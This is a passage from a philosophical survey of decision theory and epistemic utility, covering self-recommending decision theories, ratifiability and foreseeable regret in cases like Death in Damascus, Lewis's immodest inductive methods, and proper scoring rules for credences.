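where the inner sum runs over possible worlds, cr(icᵢ) is her current credence that icᵢ was her initial credence function, and u is her current utility function. Under this version, unlike the original, someone who has come to value only money would pursue money.

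Meacham says that his definition of self-recommendation applies to this second version but not strictly to the first. He admits that both versions have drawbacks. Under their evidential forms, an agent should decline the $1,000 beside a box that she can see is full, and the alcoholic should go to the bar even though she expects to start drinking there. He therefore counts the failures of CDT and EDT against them but allows that one of the two may still be the best theory overall.

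The comparison also depends on which problems count. For any theory XDT, *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) constructs a problem in which following another theory's advice, YDT's, yields more utility. If the payoffs in such a problem depend on what XDT recommends, and not on whether the agent follows it, she would do better to adopt YDT beforehand, and XDT would undermine itself.

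One response is that XDT gives the right advice even though its followers get less. The paper finds this defensible but awkward. Suppose an agent who follows XDT takes a transparent box, while one who follows YDT takes an opaque box and gets more. If the first agent chose correctly, it would be strange to say that the second chose wrongly, so the rational act would have to depend on which theory the agent follows. The paper suggests that this may amount to saying that the two agents face different problems. A defender of CDT could say the same about the agents who rewrote themselves on Monday and Wednesday, since only the Monday agent could still influence Tuesday's scan when she chose her new rule.

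## Conditions that forbid foreseeable regret

Self-recommendation concerns a whole theory, but some philosophers have asked instead whether a rational agent must approve of her individual choices. In *An immediate regret principle*, Pruss (2025) finds it plausible that a decision is irrational if learning that you have made it immediately makes it rational to regret not having decided otherwise. Regret here means judging, by the credences you have after choosing, that another choice would have been better. It does not mean disappointment at bad luck. Versions of this requirement apply to single acts, preferences over time and plans.

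### Ratifiability and Death in Damascus

Richard Jeffrey made the requirement precise in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He distinguished deciding on an act from performing it. Something might intervene between the two, so an agent who has decided on one act can still ask what she would gain from another. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives a causal version. Let U(*B* ‖ *A*) be the causal expected utility that the agent expects to assign to *B* once she has irrevocably decided on *A*. Then *A* is ratifiable if

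U(*A* ‖ *A*) ≥ U(*B* ‖ *A*) for every alternative *B*.

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable but one-boxing is not. Someone who has decided to take one box is 99% confident that box B is full, so by CDT's calculation taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000. Pruss offers his principle as an argument for two-boxing. He adds that in some stories about predictors an agent will have regrets whatever she chooses. In those stories his principle would make every choice irrational.

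In Death in Damascus, a man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo after Death has predicted where he will go. Suppose that surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, that Death's prediction is 90% reliable whichever city the man chooses, and that travelling to Aleppo lowers his payoff by 2 whether he lives or dies.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −2 | 8 |
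| Go to Damascus | 10 | 0 |

If he settles on Aleppo, he becomes 90% confident that Death is there. Aleppo is then worth (0.9 × −2) + (0.1 × 8) = −1, and Damascus is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If he settles on Damascus, Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo 7. Under CDT, each choice looks wrong as soon as he makes it, a problem philosophers call decision instability.

A follower of EDT should expect −1 if he goes to Aleppo and 1 if he goes to Damascus, so he goes to Damascus. Meacham points out that EDT cannot be unstable in the same way, because the evidential expected utility of going to Damascus is undefined on the supposition that he goes to Aleppo.

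Joyce distinguishes two principles about regret. The strong one forbids any act that the agent knows she will regret choosing. The weak one forbids such an act only if she would not regret choosing some alternative. The strong principle forbids the man from going to either city, although he has to go to one of them. The weak principle forbids neither choice.

Gibbard and Harper did not think instability counted against CDT. Any reason the man has for thinking he will go to one city is a reason to prefer the other, so they blamed his strange situation. But Meacham also discusses a version, from a 1986 paper by Richter, in which instability leaves the man worse off. The man starts halfway between the cities, an hour from each, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert at nightfall, five hours away. Each step towards Aleppo makes him more confident that Death is there, so he turns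 back, and the same happens when he walks towards Damascus. He spends four hours wandering, thirsty and tired, although he could foresee this and would have preferred to walk straight to either city.

### Deliberating until nothing changes

One reply is that the man stops deliberating too early. In a model that Skyrms published in 1990, an agent has credences about her own acts as well as about the world. She calculates the causal expected utility of each act and becomes more inclined towards the better ones. She then treats this inclination as evidence and calculates again, until the numbers stop changing. For the man, the stopping point is easy to find:

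1. Let *q* be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death is there is *d* = 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.8*q*.
2. Aleppo is worth 8(1 − *d*) − 2*d* = 8 − 10*d*, and Damascus is worth 10*d*.
3. These are equal when *d* = 0.4, which means that *q* = 0.375.

At this equilibrium he is 37.5% confident that he will go to Aleppo, and each city is worth 4 to him. One rule that leads there multiplies his credence in each act by the ratio of that act's expected utility to the average for both acts. If he starts out 80% confident that he will go to Aleppo, the rule changes his confidence to about 24%, then 36%, then 37%.

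Andy Egan's 2007 Murder Lesion case shows why the extra calculation matters. A woman is aiming a gun at a king. Killing him would be worth 10, shooting and missing would be worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Of the people in her position, 30% have a brain lesion that would make them miss. The lesion also makes people bolder, so 70% of those who have it shoot, compared with 10% of the others. At first she values shooting at 10 − (20 × 0.3) = 4. But 75% of people who shoot have the lesion, so once she has decided to shoot she values it at −5. Egan concluded that CDT wrongly requires her to shoot.

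Joyce answers that CDT requires her only to evaluate the options by her current credences. She should not act on that evaluation until she has used all her relevant evidence, including evidence about her own inclinations. Once she has, her credence that she has the lesion is one half, both options are worth 0, and CDT permits either.

He is less sure how confident she should then be that she will shoot. She ends up 60% confident if she holds fixed how likely the lesion is given each act, and 40% confident if she holds fixed how likely each act is given the lesion.

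*Decisions in dynamic settings* discusses an earlier proposal by William Harper to combine CDT with ratifiability and with the mixed strategies of game theory, which leave the choice to chance. Joyce shows that this doesn't solve Egan's problem. Deciding to toss a coin is no evidence about whether the woman has the lesion, so the toss is worth 2 to her, while shooting outright is still worth 4.

The equilibrium calculation also assumes that people can have credences about the acts they are choosing between. Spohn and Isaac Levi deny this. Rabinowicz explains in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?* that they tie credences to betting rates, but someone's willingness to bet that she will do something depends on how much she would win and how much she wants to do it, not on the odds. They also argue that such credences would be useless for making a choice. Fusco, in *Absolution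 of a Causal Decision Theorist*, describes a use for them in cases like Death in Damascus, where learning what is at stake changes the man's credences about what he will do, and these change his credences about where Death is.

Even after the man reaches equilibrium, he will regret his choice, because as soon as he knows which city he is going to, he will have reason to prefer the other. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, considers instability a real problem and develops a new "deliberational" theory to avoid it. Joyce has a similar account of deliberation, but in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* he rejects the importance Arntzenius gives to regret. He thinks it can be rational to choose an act knowing that one will regret it.

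### Arntzenius's principle

Arntzenius takes his maxim from a song by Edith Piaf: a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He turns it into a principle called Desire Reflection. If Des₁(*X*) and Des₂(*X*) are how desirable *X* is to an agent now and later, and E₁ is her present expectation, then

Des₁(*X*) = E₁(Des₂(*X*)).

The principle allows foreseeable changes of taste. Someone may like bananas better today and know that she will like oranges better tomorrow. But she should not want a banana for tomorrow's lunch if she knows that in the morning she will want an orange instead. A merchant could charge her today to change her order to a banana, and charge her again in the morning to change it back.

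Arntzenius needs only a weaker version, which requires that conditionalising on new evidence not produce a violation by itself. To support it, he imagines a friend who shares your initial credences and utilities and has since learned something. The friend is not allowed to tell you what he has learned, but he can advise you how to act. You should clearly take his advice, and your better-informed future self is like this friend.

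CDT obeys the weak principle whenever the causal situation and the act together determine the outcome. New information can then change the agent's credence in each situation, but not the value of an act in a given situation. Her present credence in each situation equals her expectation of her later credence. EDT uses credences conditional on the act, and her present conditional credence need not equal her expectation of her later one.

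In Arntzenius's example, Mary faces a version of Newcomb's problem with $10 or nothing in the opaque box, $1 in the other, and a predictor that is 90% reliable. She types her choice into a computer and then sees what the boxes hold, before anyone reads her instruction. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $9 as she types, and taking both is worth $2. Once she has seen the contents and is no longer quite sure what she typed, taking both will be worth $1 more than taking one, whatever she has seen. She knows this when she types. A defender of EDT could say that Mary's later ranking only describes which news about her past act she would welcome. Arntzenius replies that similar reversals can occur before an agent acts.

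Even full Desire Reflection does not rule out all foreseeable regret. At the man's equilibrium, Damascus is worth 4 to him. Damascus will be worth 9 if he learns that he is going to Aleppo, and 1 if he learns that he is going to Damascus. Since (0.375 × 9) + (0.625 × 1) = 4, the value he expects Damascus to have equals its present value. The same is true of Aleppo. He therefore satisfies Desire Reflection for both cities, but he is still certain to wish that he had chosen differently.

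### Betting on the Yankees

In another of Arntzenius's examples, which Meacham sets out in detail, the reversal happens before the agent acts. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. The agent must bet on one team in each game.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | 1 | −2 | 0.7 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −1 | 2 | −0.7 |

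Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win it. Whichever she hears, EDT prescribes betting on the Red Sox, since a winning bet on them pays 2 instead of 1 and a losing bet costs 1 instead of 2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and expects to lose 7 over the ten games. The announcements have no effect on the games, so a follower of CDT ignores them, bets on the Yankees every time and expects to gain 7.

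Before any announcement, EDT ranks betting on the Yankees above betting on the Red Sox, yet someone who follows EDT knows that she will prefer the Red Sox whatever she hears. EDT also fails to recommend itself here, because before the announcement it ranks the policy of always betting on the Yankees highest. Arntzenius uses the case to argue against the claim that EDT must be better because its followers end up richer.

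Arif Ahmed and Huw Price replied in 2012 that Arntzenius averages over the wrong group of bets. The agent already knows whether she will win when she bets. Among bets that people know they will win, those on the Red Sox pay more, and among bets they know they will lose, those on the Red Sox cost less. Followers of CDT make more on average only because they more often hear that they will win. A two-boxer makes a similar comparison when she says that, among people whose box B is full, those who take both boxes are richer. But someone facing an opaque box does not know which group she is in, so Ahmed and Price can consistently reject the two-boxer's comparison. Their reply is a good defence of each bet on the Red Sox, but it does not show that EDT recommends itself, because EDT would still favour backing the Yankees for someone who had to fix her bets before the announcements.

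Ahmed and Price also call the example subtly incoherent, and it is at least unclear what CDT prescribes. CDT favours the Yankees only if the agent's credence that they will win is above 2/3. Suppose she hears that she will lose her bet. If she is confident that she will back the Yankees, she must be confident that the Red Sox will win, so CDT favours backing the Red Sox. If she is confident that she will back the Red Sox, CDT favours the Yankees, so she faces the same problem as in Death in Damascus. The announcement leaves her credence in a Yankees win at 0.9 only if she initially thought she was equally likely to make either bet. She must then ignore her growing inclination towards the Yankees, which by Joyce's standard means acting too early. CDT's gain of 7 is therefore less secure than EDT's loss of 7.

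### Plans and their execution

In the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her in the morning, and she may keep the money even if she doesn't drink. By the afternoon, drinking can only make her ill. She can foresee that she will then have no reason to drink, so Kavka doubted that she could form the intention.

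Spohn argues that CDT can support drinking the toxin, by the same kind of reasoning he uses for one-boxing. In *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, he gives the general idea that a person's beliefs, desires and intentions can have effects that do not pass through her acts. The toxin puzzle is an extreme case, but people constantly respond to what they read in our faces and speech.

Michael Bratman thought it would be irrational to drink the toxin, but he wanted to explain why people should sometimes keep to a plan when they would rather not. In his example, a pianist plans to have only one glass of wine with dinner because he has to perform afterwards. At dinner he would prefer a second glass, although both before and after dinner he prefers to have only one. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman proposes that keeping to a plan is rational if, once the plan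 is over, one would be glad to have kept to it and would regret having abandoned it. The pianist meets this condition, but someone who drank the toxin would not, because she would be ill that evening and could have kept the money without drinking.

Bratman's condition thus does not support plans whose benefits come entirely from having them. Once in Florida, Gauthier's retiring farmer would have no reason to be glad that he had helped his neighbour. Nor would an agent who saw two full boxes and left the $1,000 behind have reason to be glad of her choice, although an updateless theory endorses her plan.

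One might still require that a rational agent can carry out any plan that is rational to choose. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a case in which best-equilibrium CDT, an attractive form of CDT, violates this requirement. Best-equilibrium CDT permits only ratifiable options and, if there are several, only those with the highest expected utility on the supposition that one chooses them.

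In his case the agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw that she would take only that box. She can also toss a coin to decide, and the predictor can foresee the toss but not how the coin will land. Then, before learning what the box holds, she must bet on whether the predictor foresaw how many boxes she took. If she bets "accurate", she gains $25 if she is right and loses $75 if she is wrong. If she bets "inaccurate", she gains $75 if she is right and loses $25 if she is wrong.

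| Plan | If the predictor expected one box | If the predictor expected two |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet accurate | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet inaccurate | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet accurate | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet inaccurate | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet accurate | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet inaccurate | $125 | $25 |

An agent who settles on taking one box is certain that the middle column applies, where she would do better to take both boxes and bet inaccurate. If she settles on taking both, the last column applies, and she would do better to take one box and bet inaccurate. If she settles on the toss, she thinks the two columns are equally likely, and no plan then beats tossing and betting inaccurate, which is worth $75. Best-equilibrium CDT lets her choose only this plan.

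If she instead makes the two choices separately, taking one box is ratifiable and looks best. She then bets that the prediction was accurate and ends up with $125. So she doesn't carry out the plan she would have chosen if she had made both choices together, and does better as a result. Schwarz explains that control over both choices is bad news about what the predictor has put in the box. A more permissive CDT, which allows any ratifiable option, would let her carry out the plan.

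A commenter on Schwarz's post describes a case in which an agent who follows CDT pays for a box she could have had for free. She picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has left empty the box she will end up with, put $100 in the next one and put a bill charging her $100 in the remaining one. If *x* is her credence that she will keep her first box, keeping it is worth 100*x* − 100 and exchanging it is worth 100*x* − 60. Exchanging is worth $40 more whatever *x* is, so CDT always requires it. If she picks A, she therefore pays $60 for B, which is empty and which she could have picked at the start. Schwarz agreed that she has to exchange if the predictor can foresee how she will resolve her initial indecision, and he found the case worrying.

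### Agents whose point of view changes

Meacham's test of self-recommendation excludes agents who expect to forget things or change their values. Spohn's *Reflective choice* (2025) proposes a decision rule for such agents. Its strategies specify what to do in each decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires the agent may come to have, rather than in each external situation, as ordinary strategies do. To compare these strategies, the agent also needs a view about which changes in herself would be favourable. Learning usually is, while forgetting and brainwashing are not.

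Spohn's *Strategic Rationality* develops an earlier version of the rule. The agent considers only strategies that she would carry out, given what will look best to her at each later time. She evaluates them from the better of the points of view available to her. This is her later point of view if a change is favourable, and the one she would have had without the change if it is unfavourable.

In his example, a man is going to a dinner where he will get drunk. Taking a cab both ways has a utility of −40. If he drives there, he can either drive home or leave the car and take a cab.

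| After driving there | His judgement when drunk | His judgement when sober |
|---|---|---|
| Drive home | −5 | −50 |
| Take a cab home | −30 | −30 |

A man who will be drinking while he is out knows that if he takes his car, he will drive it home. If he relied on his later judgement, he would take the car, since that judgement values driving both ways at −5 and taking a cab both ways at −40. Under Spohn's rule he evaluates the drive home by his sober judgement, which lowers the value of driving both ways to −50, so he takes a cab both ways. Driving there and taking a cab home would be better still, but he can't count on himself to do it. By contrast, someone who expects lessons to improve her taste in wine can evaluate them by the taste she will acquire.

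Under this rule, not every foreseeable regret matters. The man may resent the cab fare once he is drunk, but he already regards his drunken judgement as inferior. The rule is sensible for drunkenness but less helpful for a woman who now cares about the happiness of others and expects that she will later care only about money. Spohn treats the ranking of points of view as subjective and does not define it in other terms, so she cannot use his rule to decide which of her two selves to trust.

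### Approving of acts and approving of a theory

A theory's followers can avoid regret even when the theory does not recommend itself. In Newcomb's problem, for example, two-boxing is ratifiable, but before the predictor's scan CDT recommends adopting a one-boxing theory. The same can happen without a predictor, as in the case of Rhoda, who follows Buchak's theory. Before she knows the price of her bet, her theory ranks her own strategy below never buying. Yet when she learns that the price is low and decides to buy, she has no regrets, because her decision gives her no evidence about whether the bet will pay.

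A theory can also recommend itself and still lead to regret. Before the predictor forecasts Mary's choice, EDT assigns a value of $9 to adopting a one-boxing theory and $2 to adopting a two-boxing theory, so it endorses what its followers do. Yet Mary knows she will wish she had typed the other instruction. Death in Damascus is another example if the two roads cost the same. Death finds the man equally often whatever theory he follows, so CDT permits its own adoption, even though he will regret going to either city.

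When the road to Aleppo is more expensive, CDT fails both tests. At his equilibrium, the man goes to Aleppo with probability 0.375. If Death can foresee how he resolves his indecision, then before the forecast his prospects under CDT are worth (0.375 × −1) + (0.625 × 1) = 0.25. Always going to Damascus is worth 1, so CDT itself would recommend adopting that rule.

| Theory and case | Foreseeable regret? | Recommends itself? |
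|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theory, a choice of medicine | No | Yes |
| CDT, Newcomb's problem before the scan | No | No |
| Buchak's theory, Rhoda's bet at an unknown price | No | No |
| EDT, Mary's boxes before the forecast | Yes | Yes |
| CDT, Death in Damascus with equal roads | Yes | Yes |
| CDT, Death in Damascus with a costlier road | Yes | No |

Unlike ratifiability, self-recommendation can distinguish expected utility maximisation from Buchak's theory when an agent's decision is no evidence about the state of the world. In such cases, deciding doesn't change the credences she used to rank her options. Whichever of the two theories she follows, the option that looked best before she decided still looks best afterwards, and is therefore ratifiable.

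## Beliefs and inductive methods that rate themselves most accurate

An agent's actions depend on her credences as well as her decision theory, and philosophers have applied a similar test to credences. People use their beliefs to estimate quantities such as tomorrow's rainfall or the speed of a racehorse. They can also estimate how accurate their own beliefs are and how accurate other beliefs would have been, and they sometimes rate the other beliefs as more accurate.

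### Stable trust

Lewis raised this problem for inductive methods in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method is a function C that assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of a hypothesis *h* and a body of evidence *e*. Someone trusts the method if her credence in *h* given *e* is C(*h* given *e*). She can use the method to estimate anything, including the accuracy of inductive methods. The method is immodest if, by these estimates, no rival is more accurate.

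Lewis thinks immodesty is no reason to trust a method, since even a fortune-teller can ask her crystal ball whether crystal balls are reliable, but that a lack of immodesty is a good reason not to trust one. Suppose someone wants her estimates to be as accurate as possible but trusts a method that rates a rival more accurate. By her own estimates, she should switch to the rival. If the rival isn't immodest either, she should switch again, and she has no reason to stop until she reaches a method that is. Lewis therefore calls immodesty a necessary condition for stable trust.

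Parfit separated the truth of a theory from the benefits of believing it. This is harder for a method of forming beliefs, because the benefit Lewis has in mind is accuracy, or closeness to the truth. Someone who calculates that a rival method's estimates are closer to the truth seems to have lost her reason for relying on her own.

### Carnap's λ-methods

Lewis tried out his condition on a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap described in 1952. Suppose everything in some universe belongs to one of *k* kinds, and a sample of *s* things contains *s*ᵢ of kind *i*. The credence that the next thing will be of kind *i* is then

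(*s*ᵢ + λ/*k*) ÷ (*s* + λ).

This is the proportion of kind *i* in the sample once it is enlarged by λ imaginary things, divided equally among the kinds. The larger λ is, the more slowly the method learns from experience. Setting λ to 0 gives the "straight rule", which uses the observed proportion as the credence. For an urn of red and black balls, the credences that the next ball will be red are as follows.

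| λ | After two red balls and one black | After one red ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Lewis took over Carnap's measure of accuracy, which averages the squared errors that a method makes when it estimates the proportions in the universe from small samples. If *r*ᵢ is the true proportion of kind *i*, the most accurate method by this measure has

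λ = (1 − Σ*r*ᵢ²) ÷ (Σ*r*ᵢ² − 1/*k*).

The optimal value of λ is 0 if everything is of one kind and infinite if all the kinds are equally common. Someone who doesn't know the proportions can use her own method to estimate Σ*r*ᵢ² and put the estimate into the formula for λ. The result is the value of λ that her method recommends.

Suppose the urn holds 16 balls and she has drawn two red ones and one black. Lewis's general equation then simplifies, so that a method with value λ recommends the value

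(121λ + 272) ÷ (7λ + 112).

The straight rule recommends a λ of about 2.4. The method with that λ recommends 4.4, which in turn recommends 5.6, and someone who kept switching to the recommended method would settle at about 6.9. If she started at 20, she would come down to the same value. Only the method with a λ of about 6.9 recommends itself, and it gives a credence of 0.55 that the next ball is red.

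Lewis proved that exactly one λ-method is immodest whenever the evidence is a complete description of a sample. This seems to solve Carnap's problem of choosing λ, but if the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, the immodest method is the straight rule. After drawing a single red ball, a follower of the straight rule is certain that the next will be red. Before drawing any, she is certain that any two balls have the same colour.

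Lewis thought nobody could reasonably adopt such a method. If only immodest λ-methods are acceptable, then someone with an empty or uniform sample has no acceptable method. Lewis refused to avoid this conclusion by dropping the requirement of immodesty. He suggested looking beyond the λ-methods or, as he preferred, finding a different measure of accuracy.

### Spielman's objection

Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that Lewis had made a conceptual error in setting up his equations. Once Spielman corrected it, every admissible λ-method was immodest, and he concluded that Lewis's criterion was "of no value" for choosing among them.

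Spielman proposed that someone estimating a method's accuracy should disregard how accurate it would be in circumstances her evidence rules out. Lewis's reply, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), describes this correction as a remedy for the trouble with the straight rule and reports Spielman's proof that, with this change, every λ-method is immodest on any evidence.

The original measure averaged errors over all samples of a given size, including samples without the balls the agent had already drawn, so it counted errors that nobody in her position could make. After drawing one red ball, a follower of the straight rule expects every ball to be red. If she is right, the straight rule would give perfect estimates from any sample, but she will never have to make estimates from samples that leave out the ball she drew.

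In 1971 Lewis had considered counting only the samples that contain the agent's evidence. He thought that the straight rule would still be the only immodest method for someone with no evidence. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error under any set of probabilities is the average calculated from those probabilities. This supports Spielman, because it means that a follower of any λ-method should, before drawing any balls, expect her own future estimates to have the smallest squared errors. Lewis's result for the empty sample probably comes from an approximation in Carnap's measure, although he believed that an exact formula led to the same conclusion.

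If Spielman is right, immodesty cannot help anyone choose between a λ of 2 and a λ of 10. Lewis had warned that the condition would be useless for choosing a method if every method met it. The argument about stable trust still holds, because Spielman argued that the condition is easy to meet and gave no reason to drop it.

### Proper scoring rules

Later writers turned from methods to individual credences. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a credence *x* in some claim. The penalty is s(*x*, 1) if the claim is true and s(*x*, 0) if it is false. Someone whose own credence is *p* expects *x* to incur a penalty of

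*p* × s(*x*, 1) + (1 − *p*) × s(*x*, 0).

The rule is strictly proper if, for every *p* from 0 to 1, this sum is lowest only at *x* = *p*. If *p* always has the lowest expected penalty but sometimes ties with other credences, the rule is merely proper. Under a strictly proper rule, anyone with a precise credence expects that credence to be more accurate than any other.

Consider a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain. If the penalty is the squared distance from the truth, her expected penalty for a credence *x* is

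0.7(1 − *x*)² + 0.3*x*² = 0.21 + (*x* − 0.7)²,

which is lowest at 0.7. If the penalty is the distance itself, the expected penalty is

0.7(1 − *x*) + 0.3*x* = 0.7 − 0.4*x*,

which keeps falling until *x* reaches 1.

| Credence in rain | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, the forecaster expects to be more accurate if she becomes certain of rain, though she has no new evidence.

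Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), works out what happens if the penalty is some other power of the distance from the truth. With powers above 2, anyone who is uncertain but leans one way expects to do better by moving her credence towards 0.5, and with powers between 1 and 2, by moving it towards certainty. The forecaster with a credence of 0.7 would prefer about 0.60 if the penalty were the cube of the distance, and about 0.84 if the power were 1.5. Squared error is the only power of the distance that is strictly proper. Many other kinds of rule are also strictly proper, such as the logarithmic score, which penalises a credence of *x* by −ln *x* if the claim is true and −ln(1 − *x*) if it is false.

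Absolute error has defenders, including Paul Horwich and Patrick Maher, and it seems a natural way to measure distance from the truth. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) gives an example that counts against it. Someone is about to draw a ball from an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. Whichever ball is drawn, a person with a credence of 1/3 in each colour will have a total absolute error of 4/3, while a person with a credence of 0 in each will have a total of 1. The second person therefore counts as more accurate, even though one of the colours must come up.

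### From unknown decisions to proper scores

Levinstein admits that it is hard to see why accuracy by itself should require a strictly proper rule, and he looks for an explanation in what credences are for. His explanation builds on a series of results about the practical value of evidence. Pettigrew also names these results as forerunners of his own test.

In 1976 Peter M. Brown adapted Good's 1967 theorem about free evidence to compare ways of responding to evidence. Someone who maximises expected utility expects to do at least as well by conditionalising as by changing her credences in any other way, and for some decisions she expects to do better. Both results assume that she knows which decision she will face. Mark Schervish removed that assumption in 1989, and Levinstein uses Schervish's theorem to explain what makes proper scores special.

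In Levinstein's example, Alice must decide whether to take an umbrella.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | −1 | −2 |
| Leave it at home | −4 | 0 |

Alice should take it if her credence in rain is above 0.4. If her credence is below 0.4 and it rains, she loses 3 compared with the better choice. If her credence is above 0.4 and the day stays dry, she loses 2. Credences of 0.5 and 0.9 lead her to the same choice, so they do equally well. If Alice scores credences by how much she would lose on this one decision, her scoring rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

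Usually she doesn't know which decisions will turn on the weather, or at what credence she should switch from one option to the other. Let *q* be the threshold of the decision she will face. Let m(*q*) be how likely she thinks that threshold is, multiplied by how much she expects to be at stake. The derivation of a score has three steps:

1. If it rains, a credence of *x* leads her to the wrong choice whenever the threshold is above *x*. If it stays dry, it leads her to the wrong choice whenever the threshold is below *x*. Averaging the losses gives s(*x*, 1) = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − *q*) m(*q*) d*q* and s(*x*, 0) = ∫₀ˣ *q* m(*q*) d*q*.
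2. If her own credence is *p*, her expected penalty for acting on *x* changes at the rate (*x* − *p*) × m(*x*) as *x* increases.
3. This rate is never positive below *p* and never negative above it, so no credence has a lower expected penalty than *p*. If she leaves open every range of thresholds, *p* is the only credence with the lowest penalty, and the rule is strictly proper.

If m is constant, the result is a multiple of squared error, which suits someone who, like Eulalie, thinks every price for her bet is equally likely. Setting m(*q*) to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)) gives the logarithmic score, which suits someone who expects the most important decisions to depend on very high or very low credences. A householder considering fire insurance should care a great deal whether the chance of a fire is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. But she will probably act the same way whether it is 1 in a million or 1 in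 10 million, so even the logarithmic score does not fit her exactly.

On this account, a person's scoring rule depends on the choices she expects to face, and she doesn't need a separate theory of what makes beliefs valuable. But Levinstein starts from an agent who already has probabilistic credences and maximises expected utility. She uses that decision theory to compare different credences, whereas Pettigrew's test keeps the credences fixed and compares decision theories. In both cases, the agent averages the results of decisions she cannot yet identify, and the outcome is the same because acting on *p* maximises expected utility by the standard of *p* in each of those decisions.

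The immodesty of credences therefore can't independently support expected utility theory, because someone who rejected the theory would have no reason to score beliefs in this way. According to Pettigrew, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow have used the same technique for people who follow Buchak's theory, and Jason Konek has used it for imprecise credences.

### Choosing a measure so that rational credences pass

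Joyce argues for proper scores differently, adapting an argument from Allan Gibbard. A person with modest credences expects some other credences to be more accurate, so her own credences give her a reason not to rely on them. Joyce compares her position with saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." He adds that this reason is only *prima facie*, since people can have other reasons to change or keep their beliefs.

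He concludes from this that an acceptable scoring rule must not make a credence modest if that credence is clearly the rational one to have in some situation. For example, someone who knows that a die is fair should have a credence of 1/6 in each face. Absolute error is not an acceptable measure because it makes this credence modest.

The blog post *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) relies on a stronger assumption than the example of the die does. It assumes that for every probability function, some evidence requires a person to adopt that function and no other. If she expected another credence function to be just as accurate, she would be permitted to switch to it, which contradicts the assumption. The scoring rule must therefore be strictly proper. Alan Hájek has objected to this line of argument.

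Both arguments start from a judgement about which credences are rational and use it to support an accuracy measure that makes those credences immodest. Anyone who accepts a measure for this reason cannot then use the immodesty of those credences to show that they are rational. Immodesty also does not favour one coherent credence over another. If two forecasters with the same evidence have credences of 0.7 and 0.2 in rain, each expects her own to be more accurate.

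Lewis reasoned similarly when he gave up Carnap's measure, mean squared error. He was more confident that the straight rule was unreasonable than that this measure was right, so he took the result as evidence against the measure.

Still, a measure chosen in this way can support further conclusions. Joyce uses such measures to defend probabilism, the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. Her total squared error is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains, but it would be 0.50 if she had a credence of 0.5 in each. Given a few further conditions on the measure, anyone whose credences break the laws of probability could have had other credences that were certain to be more accurate. This result doesn't follow just from assuming that a few credences about fair dice are rational.

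But a critic of probabilism who thinks that credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain are sometimes rational can ask why only coherent credences must be immodest on this measure. Joyce can reply that the credences in his examples are uncontroversial and hers are not. That reply seems reasonable for the fair die, but much less so for the claim that every probability function is sometimes required.

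The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* answers a similar charge of circularity. Some philosophers support their view that accuracy is the only source of epistemic value by pointing out that it explains why credences should be probabilities, then use that view as a premise in their argument for probabilism. The reply is that both sides can accept that if accuracy is the only source of epistemic value, then probabilism is true. Similarly, a critic can accept that if the measure is strictly proper, incoherent credences are always less accurate by some rival's standard, without accepting the measure.

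Gibbard wanted credences to be immodest for a practical reason, because someone can't rely on modest credences when she estimates how good her options are. Levinstein cites him as doubting that a concern for truth alone requires a proper score. Gibbard's practical reason again depends on the assumption that people should act on their credences by maximising expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains that epistemic utility theory evaluates possible states of belief instead of acts, using a measure of epistemic value instead of utility. Joyce chooses this measure partly so that certain credences will pass, which makes their passing less informative. The test for decision theories differs here, because Pettigrew takes a person's utilities as given instead of choosing them so that expected utility theory will pass.

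### Scores for imprecise credences

For people with imprecise credences, even choosing the accuracy measure freely does not give the desired result. *Scoring imprecise credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) describes someone who knows that three of the ten balls in an urn are red but has no information about the other seven. The evidence seems to support only a credence of at least 0.3 that the next ball will be red, not any more exact value. Joyce holds that beliefs should be imprecise in such cases, and also that accuracy is what makes credences rational.

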